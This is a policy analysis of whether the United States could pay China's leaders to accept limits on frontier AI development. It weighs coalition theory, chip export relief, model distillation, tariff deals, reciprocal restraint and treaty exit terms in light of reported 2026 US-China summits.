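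Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, as do Saudi Arabia and Russia. G20 members could probably all accept the four broad principles without side payments, because none of the four, as announced, requires a government to stop doing anything in particular. If the British standards turn out to include limits on training or inspections of data centres, some members will refuse unless they get something in return, and Britain does not make the chips they would most like to have.

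## Whether China's leaders could be paid to restrain AI development

China is the only country whose AI developers are close to the American ones. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead at about seven months. If an agreement bound the United States but not China, Chinese developers could catch up within a year.

In the 1990s China was among the largest recipients of Western aid. Its government is now far richer than those that usually trade policy for aid, and it can put pressure on a government that offers it payment as well as accept the money.

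### How small the winning coalition is

The Communist Party's Central Committee, which has about 200 full members, formally elects the party leader. Susan Shirk's *The Political Logic of Economic Reform in China* (1993) described a selectorate of the Central Committee, retired elders and top military commanders. If every party member counts, the selectorate is about 100 million people. Xi Jinping, who has led China since 2012, needs the support of only part of the selectorate. Even the whole Central Committee is only about one in seven million of China's population.

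The published indices are less clear. The index in *The Logic of Political Survival* gives a government one point each for being civilian, choosing its leader competitively, not limiting the post to a ruling family or similar group, and having organised party competition. China appears to earn two of the four points, which puts it in the middle of the scale. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's newer index should place China much lower, because it relies on V-Dem's expert ratings and V-Dem classes China as a closed autocracy.

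In *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid*, Bormann and Hug propose measuring the size of a ruler's coalition by the population share of the ethnic groups represented in government. Han Chinese are about 91 per cent of China's population, so this measure would give Xi one of the largest coalitions in the world. It may work well in countries where ethnic groups compete for power, but in China a Han farmer has no more say than a Uyghur farmer over who leads the country.

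It is fairly safe to call Xi a small-coalition ruler, but nobody can say whether the coalition has 20 members or 2,000. It is more useful for a buyer to know who the members are. Generals and security officials almost certainly belong. The heads of the big technology companies probably don't, since in 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Jack Ma's Ant Group days before it was due and Ma could do nothing about it. If they don't belong, Xi would lose little support from a limit on AI training that cost Alibaba a lot of money. A limit that the army thought would leave it behind the American military would be much more dangerous to him.

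Even China's generals may be easy to replace. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general. Rulers do not have to pay much for the loyalty of supporters they can dismiss, so a concession that only a few of those supporters dislike should require a smaller side payment.

### What the formula gives for China

The price in the earlier formula, A = R(e^v − 1), depends on the government's revenue, R, and the loss of wellbeing that the concession causes each supporter, v. China's general budget brings in about 22 trillion yuan a year, or roughly $3 trillion. The table compares the resulting prices with the about $212 billion in aid that the main Western donors and their partners gave in 2024, before several of them made large cuts.

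| Loss to each supporter (v) | Minimum price per year | Compared with all that aid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $30 billion | 14% |
| 0.05 | $154 billion | 73% |
| 0.5 | $1.95 trillion | 9 times |

No legislature would approve the larger sums, and even the smallest, which is more than a tenth of China's official defence budget, would be hard to get approved. China could spend the money on weapons or AI chips. American voters who dislike paying a poor dictator would surely dislike paying their country's main rival more.

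The exercise cannot establish what China's leaders would accept. Nobody has measured v, and the price depends almost entirely on it. The formula also treats the whole budget as private goods for supporters, although China spends much of it on schools, pensions and railways. If only a tenth of the budget goes to keeping the coalition loyal, every price in the table falls to a tenth of its listed value, and the middle one becomes about $15 billion. The formula also leaves out deterrence, and Chinese generals may value advanced AI as a deterrent, much as North Korean generals value nuclear weapons.

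Finally, v could be negative, because China's leaders may expect to be safer under an agreement than without one. The formula would then give a price below zero, and they would join for nothing or even pay to bring others in. A buyer should therefore find out whether they object to the limits before trying to raise $154 billion.

### Chips that Beijing would not let in

Relief from export controls looks like a better form of payment because it costs American taxpayers nothing. Beijing has also asked for it, complaining about American restrictions at the two governments' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. But events in 2026 suggest that China's leaders value American chips less than that complaint implied.

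The United States has controlled exports of Nvidia's most powerful chips to China since 2022. After a summit with Xi in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of one of them, the H200, to approved customers. In January 2026 his government began reviewing applications case by case, subject to security conditions. According to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

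In July an American official told Congress that only a very small quantity of Nvidia H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By August China was letting in limited numbers under its own import licences. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the American licences are thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of these must stay outside the mainland.

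Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In early November about 600,000 of its H200 chips remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, and several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping H200s to China. The Express Tribune notes that Kress did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

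Beijing wants China to depend less on American technology, and imported chips would take customers from the Chinese chipmakers it supports. Alibaba and ByteDance want the chips, but they don't set import policy. Beijing may also be holding out for a better chip than the H200, which is now two generations old. Either way, a buyer can't get much restraint in return for chips that Beijing leaves unused.

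China also has reason to doubt that the relief would last. The American rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through foreign data centres took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It also tightened controls on designing and making advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster.

China's leaders would probably accept more limits on AI development in exchange for the machines that make advanced chips than for the chips themselves, because the machines would help them towards the independence they want. But a factory keeps producing chips after the United States stops supplying machines, so the United States would give up most of its influence over China's computing power at once.

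### Promised access and distillation

Access to American models is worth even less as a payment, because Chinese developers can get much of the benefit through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones, without needing the stronger model's weights.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows how well small models can learn from a larger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its large R1 model, and used them to train much smaller models made by Alibaba and Meta. One of the Alibaba models then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a hard American mathematics competition. DeepSeek also gave a model of the same size long practice at solving problems for itself, but this cost more and the model reached only 47 per cent.

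In February 2026 the American company Anthropic reported that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, so it is not an ideal source, but the developers had a clear incentive to do this.

Suppose official access to an American model would be worth $10 billion a year to Chinese companies, and a model distilled without permission is worth $7 billion. Promising access in return for joining an agreement would then add $3 billion. If American developers got better at spotting fraudulent accounts, so that the distilled model was worth $2 billion, the same promise would add $8 billion.

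Official access would also make distillation easier by giving Chinese developers a legitimate way to ask millions of questions. A country with strong AI developers can keep a distilled copy, so cutting off access would take away only later improvements.

The Chinese government may not want its citizens to have American models. It requires public chatbots to follow its censorship rules, and the best-known American chatbots are not officially available in China.

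However, distillation needs a stronger model to copy. If the United States kept racing and offered China access in return for restraint, China could refuse and still follow a few months behind. If American developers stopped at an agreed limit, there would soon be nothing new to copy. Unlike an offer of access, American restraint would therefore reduce what China gains by staying outside the agreement.

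### What better trade terms would be worth

Tariff relief avoids several of these problems. It adds little to China's ability to train AI, either side can reverse it, and many of the Chinese exporters who gain have links to the state or the party. The two governments also already know how to negotiate it.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the first two meetings produced a $30 billion framework for reducing tariffs and extended a trade truce until 10 January 2027. If the framework covers $30 billion of goods and cuts tariffs on them by ten percentage points, it saves traders about $3 billion a year, a tenth of the smallest price in the table.

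A larger package could be worth much more. But China also has strong bargaining power in trade, because American industry needs Chinese rare earth metals and American farmers need the Chinese market. At Shenzhen, Trump said he would ask Xi to do more for those farmers. It is therefore hard to say which government is buying concessions from the other, and Beijing may feel that it has already given enough in return for any tariff cut.

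Tying AI limits to trade would also put them at risk in unrelated trade disputes. For example, if China's reward for restraint were lower tariffs, a dispute over soybeans could end that restraint.

### What the two governments have agreed on AI

The Beijing summit in May restarted official talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials thought Washington would benefit from learning about China's progress, risks and weaknesses. Li (2026) expected the talks to cover the most advanced models, theft of intellectual property and the risks of openly published models (*US-China AI rivalry, part 1*).

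In September the American and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official accounts, which match almost word for word, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "Super Intelligence". Such a channel doesn't commit either side to limits on AI development, but it lets them ask each other whether an incident was an accident or an attack.

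In Shenzhen, Xi said China and the United States should work together to keep AI under human control and guard against its security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

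The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a similar statement limited to nuclear weapons. A week after Bessent spoke, neither government had explained how the new understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

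So far, neither government has promised to limit the training of AI models or publicly offered the other a payment for AI safety. Where they have agreed, both sides have made the same promise and neither has paid for it.

### Why matching restraint fits better than payment

A side payment compensates a country for accepting a limit that the buyer may not accept itself. With reciprocal restraint, each country's reward is that the other accepts the limit too. In the prisoners' dilemma used earlier, each country gets 2 if both race and 3 if both hold back. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1.

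Suppose the United States keeps racing and pays China to stop. China needs at least 1 in compensation to do as well as it would in a race, which leaves China with 2 and the United States with 3. If both hold back, the United States also gets 3, and China gets 3 instead of 2. With these payoffs, the United States gains nothing by racing and paying China rather than holding back too, and it does worse if China bargains for more than the minimum. Paying China would look better if the prize for racing alone were larger, but the game leaves out the danger from the American models themselves, which no payment to China would reduce.

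A matching American limit would also lower the price. Much of what Chinese generals would lose under a one-sided limit comes from falling behind the United States, so they would lose far less if American developers stopped too. If this reduced v from 0.05 to 0.01, the minimum price would fall from $154 billion a year to $30 billion. American restraint would then replace $124 billion a year in payments and, unlike money, could not help China train a forbidden model.

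It is also easier to enforce. If China cheats, the United States can resume training without having lost any money, and neither side depends on the other's legislature to approve a payment every year. Small payments could still help in minor ways, such as by covering inspection costs or compensating local governments that borrowed to build data centres.

The main obstacle is that the United States may not want to match. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare the value of an agreement, which they set at 1, with the expected value of a race:

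value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning

They assume that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe and value both at zero. In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. The table adds a case where winning is worth 2.

| Chance of winning the race | Value of racing if winning is worth 1.5 | If winning is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.27 | 0.36 |
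| 50% | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 1.08 | 1.44 |

A leader whose country has only a 20 per cent chance of winning the AI race should be very willing to join the agreement. A leader with an 80 per cent chance would refuse, though only narrowly if winning is worth 1.5. If the chance of catastrophe rose to 20 per cent, the value of racing would fall to 0.96 for that leader, and the agreement would be worth joining.

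If the United States is the reluctant one, China should pay it instead. Aarne and Petrie point out that the country that is behind could offer concessions to the one that is ahead. In this example, China gains much more from an agreement than the United States would give up, so it could offer farm purchases, steady supplies of rare earths or a crackdown on distillation and still benefit. These might also appeal to an American president more than a promise about distant risks.

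The model is very simple, and it probably overstates the weaker side's eagerness because it treats defeat as equal to extinction. Still, the usual assumption that Washington would have to pay Beijing rests mostly on China being the autocracy, and which country is ahead may matter more.

### Beijing's own reasons to want limits

Chinese leaders said they wanted AI under human control well before Shenzhen. The government's Global AI Governance Initiative used almost the same words in October 2023. In 2024 a national standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* that lists the possibility of AI copying itself, seeking power and trying to take control from humans. Finke notes that leading AI figures from both countries have signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with that from nuclear war.

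Chinese scientists have gone further than officials. In Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, joined Western colleagues in proposing red lines for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

Selectorate theory gives these statements some support. Small-coalition rulers usually gain little from lowering the risk of disaster, but an AI that escaped human control, or that helped millions of people to organise, would threaten the party's hold on power, and losing power would directly hurt the winning coalition. China's leaders might therefore want some limits even if they cared nothing for the rest of humanity.

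China's leaders might also give up fairly little by accepting the limits. Under the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the government wants AI agents and devices in use across 90 per cent of the economy's key areas by 2030. It can pursue most of that goal with existing models, so a ban on the very largest training runs would interfere with it much less than a ban on AI products would.

There are reasons to discount all this. A country that is behind has an interest in slowing down the country ahead, whatever it thinks of the danger. "Human control" may also mean the party's control over what chatbots write. An offer to let foreign inspectors into China's data centres would be much better evidence than a speech, but no Chinese official has publicly made one.

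Even so, the statements affect how much the United States should pay. If Beijing wants limits for its own reasons, a payment would buy restraint that was coming anyway, and Chinese negotiators have good reason to hide this. An American offer to match specific, inspected limits would be a good test of whether Beijing wants them. A government that only wanted to slow the United States would probably object to the inspections, whereas an offer of money would attract that government as well as one that wanted limits.

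### Leaders and local officials

Xi's long rule is an advantage in one respect, because a secure leader is cheaper to keep compliant.

Xi turned 73 in June 2026 and has no publicly known heir. The next party congress, in 2027, could extend his rule or begin a handover. Past changes of leader suggest that a successor who keeps Xi's supporters would probably keep his agreements, while a successor from a rival faction might not. Nobody outside the leadership can usefully estimate how likely either possibility is.

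Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a five-year agreement signed in 2027 would be in force mostly after he left office. At Shenzhen he told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts already saw American politics, the new chip curbs and the unfinished tariff deal as threats to the truce.

Xi might also try to comply but fail because local officials hid violations from him. During a national campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local officials in some industrial provinces under-reported emissions until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Officials who count on a data centre for growth and prestige would have a similar reason to hide how it was being used.

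### What happens when the gap closes

A limit on computing power would let both countries train models up to the same size, so the American lead would probably shrink. If China's chance of winning rose from 20 to 50 per cent, the value of racing in the table above would rise from 0.27 to 0.68. Staying in the agreement would still be better, but by much less. If winning is worth 2, leaving becomes worthwhile once China's chance exceeds about 56 per cent, and a few months of secret preparation might be enough to reach that level. China would also have less to fear from American export controls once it could make good enough chips at home.

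The change has the opposite effect on the United States, whose chance of winning falls as China catches up. An agreement may therefore be easiest to reach when the two are nearly level and each can quickly see what the other is doing. China now has more reason than the United States to join, but may later have more reason to leave.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, a useful precedent, allowed Japan three-fifths of the battleship tonnage of Britain or the United States. In 1934, when its leaders would no longer accept the lower figure, Japan gave notice that it would withdraw, and the limits ended two years later. An AI agreement with equal limits would avoid that grievance, but it would require the leading country to give up its lead.

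Finke's paper focuses on how such an agreement should end. None of the treaties it surveys, from nuclear arms control to the Paris climate agreement, sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most just allow members to leave. For an AI agreement among China and the NATO countries, Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out when it would be safe to raise the limit. If the members could not agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

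A member could also leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months. The aim is to let members respond if a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up.

Four months' notice gives much less protection against a member that plans its departure. China or the United States could spend a year designing a new data centre, ordering the equipment and preparing the training data before giving notice, and then start the forbidden run on the day the notice expired. The other side would have only four months to prepare. A longer notice period would help, but a government that felt seriously threatened might ignore it. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason the great powers would keep to such an agreement, and says it matters most if they still expect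 to gain from trade.

Developers who expect the limit to end with the five-year term will spend the last year preparing, as Finke points out, and each government will suspect the other of helping them. The chance of renewal reduces this risk only if both sides believe renewal could happen.

If the two governments add trade benefits to matching limits, they should hold back a good part of the benefits until renewal. A tariff cut that begins in the sixth year gives China a reason to stay in the agreement when the gap may have closed. But the cut would depend on a president who had not negotiated it, so Beijing would be wise to discount it heavily.
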